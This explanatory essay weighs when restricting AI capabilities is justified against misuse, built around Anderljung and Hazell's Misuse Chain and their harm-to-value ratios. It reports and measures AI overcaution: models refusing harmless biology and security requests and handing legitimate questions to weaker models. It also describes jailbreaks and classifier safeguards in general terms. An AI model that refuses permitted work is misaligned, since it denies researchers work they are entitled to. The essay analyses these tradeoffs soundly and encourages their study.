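# When are restrictions on AI capabilities warranted to prevent misuse?

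## The paper and its model of how misuse causes harm

A society that wants to reduce deliberate harm done with artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide where to intervene. For example, a phishing email tricks its reader into handing over a password or other sensitive information, and a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write convincing ones quickly. The company that runs the model could make it refuse, the email provider could filter out the message before anyone reads it, or the police could trace and prosecute the sender. Making the model refuse changes what it will do for every user, including a marketing department that only wants to write to its customers, while filtering and prosecution leave the model unchanged.

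In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked when society should limit AI capabilities instead of relying on defences and penalties that act later. They argue that targeted restrictions will be warranted for some misuses, even though nearly every measure against misuse also hinders some legitimate use. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The paper is conceptual and contains no new experiments. It offers a model of how misuse leads to harm, a ratio for weighing misuse against legitimate use, and three conditions that favour restriction. Anderljung and Hazell published a shorter account, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, in August 2023.

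### The dispute over Stable Diffusion

The question was under debate in Washington when the paper was written. In August 2022 the company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text descriptions. Similar models already existed, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Stable Diffusion's code and weights (the trained parameters) were open and that it could run at home on fairly cheap hardware. People could use OpenAI's rival system, DALL-E 2, only on OpenAI's terms, which set tight limits on content. Nobody could enforce such limits on people running Stable Diffusion at home.

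In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the White House science office, urging them to restrict access to models of this kind. She cited violent and pornographic pictures that users had already made. In October she sent a second letter, about AI and biological weapons. According to DataGuidance, she compared dual-use AI with physical resources such as molecules.

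Ryan Khurana, of the generative AI company WOMBO.ai, answered the first letter in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). Khurana argued that every general-purpose tool has bad side effects, and that the law should hold the person who commits a crime responsible afterwards instead of restricting the tool beforehand. Khurana made one exception, for tools built to enable the harm. Khurana also expected open access to help defenders, since the same technology can detect and remove illicit images.

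ChatGPT appeared that November, and within months criminals were discussing language models on dark-web forums. Anderljung and Hazell took this as a clear sign that phishers were using the models. Their position is between Eshoo's and Khurana's. Like Khurana, they prefer to act late, but they allow many more exceptions.

### What counts as misuse

In the paper, misuse means the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. For example, a doctor who injures a patient by trusting a faulty diagnostic system has not misused AI in this sense.

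The definition also leaves out AI systems that go wrong on their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, separates misuse from misalignment, in which a system behaves in ways people did not intend. In misuse, the user supplies the harmful aim, and the system may follow its instructions faithfully. The two can occur together, but they call for different remedies, because making a model more obedient does not stop it from helping a criminal.

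Anderljung and Hazell admit that people disagree about what is harmful. For example, the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, in part to curb surveillance and military uses. Anderljung and Hazell describe these as uses that the US government considers misuse, and the Chinese government would probably disagree. Their model can help a decision-maker choose where to act against a misuse, but someone must first decide, on other grounds, that the use should be prevented.

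### The Misuse Chain

The paper divides misuse into three stages, called the Misuse Chain. An actor gains the capabilities needed to do harm, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Measures at the first stage are capability restrictions, and those at the second and third are downstream measures.

Anderljung and Hazell illustrate the chain with pornographic deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people made without their consent. At the first stage, a company can block its image generator from producing sexual imagery, and can decline to publish the model so that nobody can remove the block. Once such an image exists, social media platforms can identify it and stop people from sharing it. Afterwards, a person who has made explicit images of minors can lose access to the system and face prosecution.

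#### Gaining the capability

How much AI adds at the first stage depends on what the actor could already do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses a user's effective capability as a function of the user's unaided capability, the AI system's capability, and the user's other access to tools, information and similar resources. The function contains no numbers and does not assume that AI always helps. It is useful here because it separates the things a restriction can act on. Anderljung and Hazell's first-stage measures apply to the model itself, the inputs developers need to build AI, or the other things an attacker needs besides AI.

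A developer can restrict a model by removing dangerous material from its training data so that the model never learns it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calls this shaping capabilities and distinguishes it from gating them, where the model has the knowledge but safeguards keep users from reaching it. These safeguards include training the model to refuse and running a second model to check for unsafe requests or answers. Users can sometimes get past them with a specially written prompt, called a "jailbreak". In 2024, government testers in the United States and Britain found that the models of the time were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks.

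Removing the knowledge avoids that weakness but has others. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), filtering training data may work better against complex harmful behaviour, such as help with weapons development, than against simple things like offensive text. Developers also struggle to find every harmful item in the large datasets they now use. And some harmful skills can't be separated from useful ones, since the same ability to write good code helps both honest programmers and hackers.

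Other restrictions on the model concern who may use it and how. Under structured access, an idea the paper takes from the researcher Toby Shevlane, people use a model through a controlled service without receiving the model itself. The service is usually an application programming interface (API), through which the user's software sends requests to the company's computers and gets back answers. The company can then filter outputs, keep logs, cut off users whose requests look suspicious over time, and tighten its rules when a new danger comes to light. A company that has published an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, can do none of this and cannot take the release back.

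Companies can add checks on users to such a service. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes limiting access to dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and vetted purposes. The most restrictive option is not to build a system at all, which Anderljung and Hazell recommend when the system's purpose is to cause harm.

Restrictions can also apply earlier, to the inputs to AI, which include chips, data and published research insights. The US chip controls are one example. Another would be a rule requiring cloud computing companies to verify their customers' identity, as banks do, before renting out hardware that could be used to train or run a harmful system. Measures this early are likely to be blunt, because the same chips can train a model for hospitals or a model for surveillance, and the seller may not know which the buyer intends.

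An attacker usually needs more than AI. Someone with a list of toxic molecules still has to make the chemicals, and a propagandist with a thousand fluent messages still needs authentic-looking accounts to post them. Anderljung and Hazell therefore include restrictions on non-AI inputs in the first stage, and for chemical weapons they think these restrictions probably matter more than any on AI. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) makes a similar case for biology. Turning a digital design into a physical agent requires synthetic DNA, so companies that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences regardless of which AI model, if any, helped with the design. This screening doesn't limit what other people can do with the model.

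#### Causing harm, and the response

Second-stage measures try to reduce the damage once somebody has the capability and is using it. The most familiar example is the spam filter. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it. A filter can classify a message by its sender, its links and its resemblance to known frauds, without establishing who wrote it or with what software.

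Punishment is only one part of the third stage. US computer crime law provides for up to ten years in prison and often punishes an attempt whether or not it succeeded. The response can also move costs onto those who can prevent the next case. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, cardholders can dispute fraudulent charges above 50 dollars, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. The response can also change the rules to make the next misuse harder. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them. Partly as a result, the federal government's comment website later added CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated submissions.

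### Restrictions that amend a misuse

A first-stage measure can be useful by stopping a misuse or by amending it, which means changing its form so that later measures work better.

Traceability is the main example. A company that offers an image model through an API can put an invisible watermark in every picture. Someone can still make a deceptive image with the model, but platforms can recognise it as AI-made and label or remove it. Anderljung and Hazell also describe giving each copy of a model its own fingerprint, so that investigators can trace a harmful picture to the user who received that copy. Request logs can help investigators in a similar way.

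The idea works outside AI too. The *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, published in 2026 by GEN, a biotechnology magazine, asked the US Congress to make DNA companies keep records of orders as well as screen them. It argues that knowing they can be traced is enough to deter some people from misuse. Keeping records blocks no orders and barely burdens honest customers, so amending appeals to anyone worried about losing legitimate use. But it depends on the later stages. A watermark achieves nothing if no platform checks for it, and a log of who designed a nerve agent may help only after people have been harmed.

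### Why later measures are the default

Anderljung and Hazell advise developers and policymakers to prefer downstream measures where possible, because decision-makers have more information later in the chain. Early on, they see only that a person wants access to a model or has asked it a question. By the later stages there is an output, and often a record of what the person did with it. Someone who asks how best to break into a particular network may be a criminal or the security specialist whose job is to protect it. The company behind the model often cannot tell which, but a court usually can. Rules made with less information restrict more innocent people. For example, a ban on all text about violence would stop a model from discussing many novels.

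This argument depends on what people know at each stage, so it weakens if a company can learn more at the start. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes using classifiers to sort a model's outputs into risk categories, and giving users an answer only if their verified credentials meet the requirements for its category. The security specialist would then get an answer that an anonymous stranger would be refused. The scheme is theoretical, and how to verify the credentials remains an open question. Credentials also show only who someone is, which is weaker evidence than what they went on to do.

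The paper lists several cases where society already departs from the default. Internet providers block or slow access to sites that host pirated material. International treaties govern the development and possession of chemical and biological weapons as well as their use, and the Chemical Weapons Convention treats certain chemicals from the last stage of production as weapons themselves. Commercial drones came with "geofences", virtual boundaries that set off a warning and made the drone hover in place when it reached them.

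Later events have weakened the drone example. DJI (2025), which makes the drones, replaced its no-fly zones with warnings in several European countries from January 2024 and in the United States from January 2025. Its reasons were that the operator bears final responsibility and that Remote ID, which identifies drones in the air, has made detection and enforcement much easier. In the terms of the Misuse Chain, DJI dropped a restriction once traceability had strengthened the later stages, which fits the paper's default better than its exception. The no-fly zones were also an odd example of a measure against misuse, because DJI says it introduced them to keep pilots from entering restricted airspace unintentionally, and the paper's definition of misuse excludes accidents. The weapons treaties are a much stronger precedent, because they deal with deliberate harm that is hard to defend against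 and that no later penalty can undo.

### The 2025 journal version

A revised version appeared in the journal *AI & Society* as Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025), *Protecting society from AI misuse*. It keeps the 2023 version's thesis, the Misuse Chain and the three example cases (toxins, harmful images and phishing). Moritz von Knebel works on the geopolitics of AI.

The 2023 and 2025 abstracts differ in a few places that bear on the argument. In the 2023 abstract, restrictions are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and targeted ways to intervene exist. In the 2025 abstract, they are warranted "in some circumstances" when these conditions hold. The earlier wording reads as if meeting the three conditions is enough to justify a restriction. On the most natural reading of the later wording, a restriction could meet all three and still do more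 harm than good.

The revision is firmer on non-AI inputs. The 2023 abstract called for "some restrictions", but Anderljung and colleagues now call for "new restrictions" and give DNA synthesis screening as their example. A 2023 executive order made buying synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders a condition of federal research funding, as CSET explained in *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*. Most commercial providers had already committed to screening through an industry consortium, but some had not, and the funding condition does not bind buyers without federal grants. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the campaign for mandatory screening in 2026. Biosecurity specialists had by then spent years discussing a law to require it, but none had passed, mHealthSpot reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic join push to block AI-assisted bioweapons development*.

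## Weighing prevented harm against lost use

In the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, losing legitimate use can affect people besides the would-be user. For example, Anderljung and Hazell write that if developers deny academics access to the most advanced models for fear of misuse, society becomes less able to learn what those models can do and where they fail. To judge whether a measure is worth such losses, Anderljung and Hazell propose estimating two ratios and multiplying them.

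### The two ratios

The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuses with the total value of legitimate uses, before anyone intervenes:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Harm and value include effects on third parties. If the ratio is above 1, the misuses do more harm than the uses do good.

The Targetedness Ratio describes the measure itself:

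Targetedness Ratio = (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The true-positive rate is the share of misuses that the measure catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate uses that it treats as misuse. The effects are the fractions of harm or value that the measure removes in the cases it flags. For example, refusing a request may remove all its value, while passing it to a weaker model removes only part.

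The product of the two ratios is the harm that a measure prevents divided by the value that it destroys. The harm prevented is the number of misuses times their average harm, the true-positive rate, and the measure's average effect on misuses. Multiplying the matching four terms for legitimate uses gives the value destroyed. If the product of the ratios is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than the value it destroys. An outright ban completely stops all legitimate use and all misuse, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and the product equals the Value Ratio. By this test, a ban is worthwhile only if the system does more harm than good.

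The 2023 paper defines the Targetedness Ratio in words as the percentage fall in use value divided by the percentage fall in harm, which is the inverse of its own formula. Anderljung and Hazell must have meant the formula, because elsewhere they treat a high ratio as good.

### A worked example

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 legitimate requests, each worth $1, and 100 harmful ones, each causing $2,000 of damage. The harm totals $200,000 and the value $1,000,000, so the Value Ratio is 0.2. A strict filter catches 90% of harmful requests and halves the harm from those it catches, but it also blocks 1% of legitimate requests entirely. Its Targetedness Ratio is (90 ÷ 1) × (0.5 ÷ 1), or 45, and multiplying the two ratios gives 9. A lenient filter also halves the harm from the requests it catches, but it catches only 30% of harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones.

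| Measure | Harm prevented | Use value lost | Ratio | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | $90,000 | $10,000 | 9 | $80,000 |
| Lenient filter | $30,000 | $1,000 | 30 | $29,000 |
| Outright ban | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.2 | −$800,000 |

The lenient filter has by far the better ratio of prevented harm to lost use, but the strict one prevents another $60,000 of harm and loses another $9,000 of use, which leaves society $51,000 better off. The ratio can show whether a measure is better than doing nothing, but ranking the options by it can give the wrong order. A decision-maker choosing between the filters should compare the extra harm prevented with the extra use lost.

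Even the strict filter blocks 10,000 legitimate requests to catch 90 misuses, or about 111 for each one. This can happen with an accurate filter because misuse is rare. With only 10 misuses, the same filter would block about 1,111 legitimate requests for each one caught, and its ratio would fall to 0.9.

Checking whole models raises the same problem. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes that certain biological AI models undergo a review of risks and benefits. Most biological models so far pose no substantial risk, so reviewing all of them would delay a lot of harmless work. The proposal therefore limits reviews to models that can reasonably be expected to have a dangerous capability or whose training will use sensitive biological data.

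### Measured error rates

Anderljung and Hazell ended their paper by calling for empirical estimates of the tradeoff. Some of the most detailed figures since then concern Anthropic's classifiers, separate models that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a version aimed at chemical weapons. With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of attempts to get around its safety training, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic's announcement of the paper describes as not statistically significant.

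The second generation refused fewer harmless queries, 0.05% during a month of live use, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. If a filter caught 95% of the misuses in the worked example, it would block 40 harmless requests for each misuse caught at a false-positive rate of 0.38%, and about five at a rate of 0.05%.

Prevented harm is harder to measure than lost use. The 95% figure comes from attacks that researchers assembled for a test, and real attackers may behave differently. For the second generation, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a different main measure, the number of serious vulnerabilities that testers found per thousand queries. They found one such vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is encouraging but doesn't measure the share of real misuse that the system catches.

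Real cases are little help in estimating how much harm restrictions prevent, because nobody can count the misuses that went unnoticed. In September 2026 Common Dreams reported that Anthropic had banned several accounts over eight months for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Those are only the detected cases, and some may have been legitimate research. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world. It attributes these gaps partly to the pace at which companies develop and release models, which makes realistic testing difficult.

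Models can be worse than a classifier at deciding what to refuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) includes a test in which models screened 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless biological sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37. If a filter in the worked example had these error rates, and each refusal removed all the harm or value, the ratios of prevented harm to lost value would be about 0.8 and 0.3, so the loss would be larger in both cases. But these sequences are much harder to tell apart than ordinary requests, and screening for toxins is defensive work, so refusing the stand-ins was also a loss.

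Developers also differ widely in which biology requests their models decline. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on requests they should decline from the general public and on 144 harmless biology prompts they should always answer. Refusal rates on the requests that should be declined differed by more than 90 percentage points between the most and least cautious models.

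### The cost to biologists and security specialists

Anthropic's corrections suggest that its early biology safeguards were too broad. Its model Claude Fable 5 passed some biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results, to a less capable model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that reduced these handoffs by about 85% in testing.

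Professional biologists have complained too. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* says that models that refuse too readily disrupt legitimate work. It quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who described his daily experience with the leading models in May 2026 as "one of frustration". In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist who was designing a Lassa fever vaccine after a call from the Nigerian government describes how safeguards hindered the work.

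Security specialists face a similar problem, because they often have to do what an attacker would do. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it (quoted by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI offer verified specialists models that refuse less often, but specialists complain that even after verification, the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. In *The safety penalty* (2026), Bianco argues that increasingly restrictive models also hamper security teams responding to an attack.

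These accounts show that the losses are real, but they come mostly from people frustrated enough to complain, and none puts a value on the lost work. The worked example assumed that a blocked request is worth $1, like any other. If the filter mostly blocks specialists, and their requests are worth $10 each, it destroys $100,000 of value and its ratio falls from 9 to 0.9.

Even a correct total leaves out who bears the loss. A filter could have an excellent ratio of prevented harm to lost use and still place most of the loss on the scientists with the fewest alternatives. Ten thousand refusals are a nuisance when spread over ten thousand people, but they could end a project when concentrated on a few laboratories. Verifying users can shift the burden again. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher worries that special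 access will go to selected institutions while ordinary academics, including many in Brazil, get blanket refusals.

### Privacy and running costs

The formula counts a legitimate use as affected only if the safeguard mistakes it for misuse. But monitoring can also harm people whose requests go through. Clifford notes in *Preventing AI Misuse* that it can compromise privacy, though companies can reduce the problem by reporting general patterns of misuse without staff reading individual conversations. If monitoring made each request in the worked example worth one cent less, the total loss would be about $10,000, the same as the loss from the strict filter's false positives.

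Verification places a greater burden on users. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes being interrupted by Anthropic's safeguards while fixing a security flaw in their own product. To apply for an exemption, the engineer would have had to provide an identity document, wait several working days and give up any exemption from data retention. Data retention is a serious concern in security work. InternetUA reports that an undisclosed software flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and that criminals can exploit it if the details leak before a fix is ready.

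Safeguards also cost money to build and run. Anderljung and Hazell's ratio leaves this out, although they say that very large potential harms justify spending more on designing a well-targeted measure. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of computing, and the second generation adds about 1%. If answering the million requests in the worked example cost $100,000, the first generation would add $23,700, more than twice what the strict filter loses through false positives. The second would add about $1,000. Development costs are mostly fixed, so they matter less for a system with many users. A filter with a ratio of 9 may therefore be worth its cost to a large company but not to a small one.

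### What would have happened anyway

An estimate of the harm a restriction prevents should exclude harm that would happen even with the restriction in place. For example, a criminal whose request is refused may write the phishing email by hand or use another model.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a framework for assessing marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do. The analyst identifies a specific threat, then assesses how large the risk is without the new technology and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the technology adds to the risk, considers how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues developed the framework for open-weight models, which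 they compared with closed models and with older tools such as web search. They concluded that the research then available was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose 80% of the harm the strict filter seems to prevent would happen anyway by other means. The filter then prevents only $18,000 of harm, and its ratio falls from 9 to 1.8. But legitimate users also have alternatives. If they recover 80% of their lost value from other models or from books, the loss is only $2,000 and the ratio is 9 again, although the net gain has fallen from $80,000 to $16,000. A critic who counts the alternatives available to criminals should therefore also count those available to legitimate users.

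The alternatives to a restricted model may not be equally useful to attackers and defenders. A professional criminal may run an unrestricted model that a hospital's security team is not allowed to install. Defenders can also have the advantage. InternetUA reports that some security teams now run open-weight models on their own computers, and a less skilled attacker might not be able to do the same.

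### Rare catastrophes

The formula works best for frequent misuses such as fraud, where past cases give some idea of the average harm. It is much less useful for a misuse that has never happened and might kill thousands of people. Anderljung and Hazell argue that when the potential harm is severe, even a fairly blunt restriction may be justified. Whether it is justified depends on how likely the misuse is, which experts may estimate very differently.

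Suppose an attack would cause $10 billion of damage, and estimates of its yearly probability range from one in a million to one in a thousand. A filter would prevent 45% of the expected harm and cost $1 million a year in lost use. At the lowest estimate, it would prevent $4,500 of expected harm a year, or 0.45% of its cost. At the highest, it would prevent $4.5 million, or 4.5 times its cost. Measuring the filter's false-positive rate more precisely would do little to settle whether it is worth using, because this thousandfold range comes from uncertainty about the probability of an attack.

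If the two estimates are equally likely, the average probability is about one in 2,000 and the ratio is about 2.25, which favours the filter. Nearly all of that result comes from the higher estimate, so a pessimistic guess with little evidence behind it could justify a burdensome restriction. But ignoring the higher estimate would be just as hard to defend, because the absence of past attacks is weak evidence about a new capability.

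A decision-maker can instead work out how likely the attack must be for the expected harm prevented by the filter to outweigh the lost use. Here that threshold is about one in 4,500 a year. The probability is still uncertain, but judging whether it is above or below the threshold is easier than estimating it exactly.

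## Three conditions for restriction, tested on three cases

Decision-makers often lack the figures needed to estimate the two ratios. Anderljung and Hazell therefore also name three conditions that favour restricting a capability: measures at the later stages of the Misuse Chain do not work well enough, the harm from misuse is large, and the capability can be restricted without losing much legitimate use.

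### Whether a restriction must meet all three

The 2023 abstract joins the conditions with "and", which suggests that a restriction must meet all of them, and Anderljung and colleagues kept the "and" in 2025. But Anderljung and Hazell wrote in their shorter account that restrictions are most warranted when "some or all" of the conditions hold. This looser version fits their examples better.

One example is DeepNude, an app that used AI to remove the clothes from people in photographs. Anderljung and Hazell argue that society should prefer such a capability not to exist. DeepNude does great harm and has almost no legitimate use, so its Value Ratio is high enough on its own to justify an outright ban, even though a ban is not targeted. They say much the same about software built to remove watermarks from AI-made images.

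A ban on DeepNude is well targeted if the analyst counts the uses of all image software, because it leaves every other image editor alone, but not if the analyst counts only the uses of this one app. The ban is justified either way, but in closer cases this choice could decide whether a restriction looks targeted.

"Large harm" also has two meanings in the paper. DeepNude's harm is large compared with its benefits, which can justify a ban. A drug-discovery model might contribute to a terrible attack and still do more good than harm overall. In that case the possible harm justifies spending a lot on a careful restriction, but not giving up the model.

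An invisible watermark burdens honest users so little that it can be worthwhile against fairly modest harms. But it doesn't quite fit the condition that later measures work badly, because a watermark relies on those measures. The shorter account has a better version of this condition, that other approaches have limited effect "if applied alone".

### How a good defence weakens the case

The strict filter in the worked example prevented $90,000 of harm and cost $10,000 in lost use, a ratio of 9. If a later defence removes 95% of the harm from each misuse, the average harm falls from $2,000 to $100, and the filter prevents only $4,500. It still costs $10,000 in lost use, so its ratio falls to 0.45. The filter stops being worthwhile once the defence removes more than about 89% of the harm.

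The lenient filter would still pass, because it would prevent $1,500 of harm and lose $1,000 of use. A strong defence can therefore be a reason to loosen a restriction rather than drop it.

This calculation assumes that the defence works equally well against the misuses that the filter catches and those it misses. If the filter catches only clumsy criminals whom the defence would have stopped anyway, the filter prevents no additional harm. If all the remaining harm comes from misuses that the filter catches, the filter prevents $5,000 of harm, and the ratio is still only 0.5.

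Whether later measures are good enough also depends on which ones the decision-maker controls. The US government can do little about AI surveillance in China once the Chinese authorities have the chips, and Anderljung and Hazell think this partly explains the US export controls. Nuclear weapons are their clearest example. Missile defences may make a confrontation more likely and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to keep the weapons from spreading.

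The same reasoning can mislead a company. An AI developer that can't control people's email filters may conclude that it must restrict its model, even if improving the filters would be better for society.

### Toxins

In 2021, researchers at the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals prepared a talk for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons. Their model MegaSyn designs possible drug molecules and normally penalises those it predicts will be toxic. For the talk, they reversed the penalty so that the model favoured toxic molecules. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that the model produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the researchers' software predicted would be even more toxic.

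The researchers had never thought about how someone might misuse their work until the invitation arrived. That is a reason not to rely on developers to notice such dangers unprompted.

Anderljung and Hazell think this case meets their conditions. An attacker could strike in so many places that defence is difficult, and punishment comes after people have died. If users could reach drug-discovery models only through an API, the developer could block molecules above a certain predicted toxicity, keep logs, and approve exceptions for scientists working on countermeasures. Some attackers could still train their own model, but Anderljung and Hazell think it is worth reducing the number of people who can do harm.

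Controlling access also suits this kind of model better than removing its dangerous capabilities. MegaSyn has to predict toxicity to avoid it, so a version that could not predict toxicity would be worse at designing safe drugs. Ekins later also recommended waitlists and API access, but asked whether people might use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science.

#### From a molecule to a weapon

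One objection is that a list of molecules is not a weapon. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, makes this point, noting that nobody made or tested any of the new molecules, so the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a model but not how toxic its designs are. Von Csefalvay also objected in *A different shade of grey* (2022) that the world already has enough chemical weapons. Someone able to make VX has little need of a new molecule, although a new one might escape controls that list specific chemicals. Anderljung and Hazell say existing controls may need updating for this reason.

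Their main answer to the objection is to control synthesis, for example by having chemical synthesis companies screen orders and cooperate with the police.

Some of the best evidence on screening comes from DNA synthesis. This evidence bears only indirectly on MegaSyn, because nerve agents are not made from DNA, but synthetic DNA can be used to make viruses or protein toxins such as ricin. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a study, published in October 2025, in which researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer. The redesigned versions got past the screening systems that DNA companies use. The researchers worked confidentially with those companies and others for ten months, and published only after improved screening was widely in use. They also made their data and code available through a form of structured access, in which an expert committee decides who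 may see the more hazardous parts.

The study did not test whether the redesigned proteins would work in a living body, but it shows that screening needs regular updates as AI improves, and that companies can make those updates quickly when someone warns them.

#### Who has to screen

Screening can also fail because a company doesn't do it. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* described most screening as voluntary and uneven. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the stricter policy the White House issued that November. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

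The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Like the earlier funding condition, it does not cover private buyers, though bills pending in both houses of Congress would.

Partial coverage may still help. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, models an attacker's choices. In the model, screening achieved almost nothing when few companies did it, but it improved quickly once coverage passed 50 to 60%. The institute recommends aiming for 80%. The benefit depends on attackers not knowing which companies screen, so the institute advises against publishing a list. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) similarly compared safeguards to speed cameras, which work less well when drivers know where they are. The exact thresholds are uncertain because they depend on assumptions about how easily the risk of being caught deters an attacker.

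Screening also seems to place little burden on legitimate users. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted customer checks cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. It also cites a British estimate that mandatory screening would bring society £3.50 for every £1 spent. That benefit comes from preventing pandemics, so the estimate, like any calculation about rare catastrophes, depends on a risk that is hard to measure. If the true risk were a quarter of what the analysts assumed, the benefit would fall below the cost.

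Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are making similar efforts, which Hopkins (2026) examines in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Hopkins suggests that American purchasing rules could spread screening abroad. There is already at least one example, a German supplier that told the IFP researchers it had adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

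#### Safeguards on the models

Developers of specialised biological AI have done much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. Most such tools pose little danger, so a lack of safeguards isn't necessarily a problem. More worryingly, another study cited in the report rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. The rating itself took accessibility into account, so some overlap between high-rated and open-source tools was inevitable.

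Safeguards on general-purpose models are stronger, but they show why Anderljung and Hazell prefer later measures where those work. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more dangerous, though Anthropic acknowledged that such work could also lead to better vaccines and treatments. A responsible funder would have reviewed the application knowing far more about the applicants than Anthropic did. But Anthropic could not be sure that the funder was responsible, and refusing does little harm compared with helping to make a virus more dangerous.

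### Harmful images

Anderljung and Hazell expected filters on image prompts to miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Someone could get a violent picture by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid, while a filter might refuse anything containing the words "breast stroke". At the time, DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They predicted that such filters would most likely block many more harmless requests than harmful ones.

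They therefore favoured watermarks and fingerprints. They also proposed that developers train classifiers to identify which model made an image, even if the model is open. Developers would offer these classifiers only through an API, making it harder for attackers to learn how to evade them.

The prediction about filters is plausible, but it doesn't show that filters do more harm than good. The strict filter in the worked example is worthwhile even though it also blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

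Labels also work much better against deception than against sexual abuse. Voters can ignore a picture of a politician once they learn it is fake, but a woman whose colleagues pass around a fake nude of her is humiliated even if everyone knows that AI made it.

#### The EU's ban

European law now combines labels with restrictions. It has required labels on deepfakes since August 2026, and it requires AI-made content to carry marks that software can detect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of older systems had until 2 December to add the marks, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

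On the same day, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that removing such content afterwards or disclosing its origin is "not nearly enough".

The ban covers apps like DeepNude, but it also applies to systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported that the ban followed outrage over nude images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Grok has many legitimate uses, so the argument for banning DeepNude outright does not apply to it.

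Companies can still offer general-purpose systems if they include adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). These safeguards are close to the kind of filter that Anderljung and Hazell distrusted, but they may work better here than the two expected because the law covers a narrow category. A company can't easily tell whether the person in a photograph has consented, but it can refuse to make any sexual image of a real person and lose little legitimate use. A filter for violent or political images would block far more journalism, satire and art.

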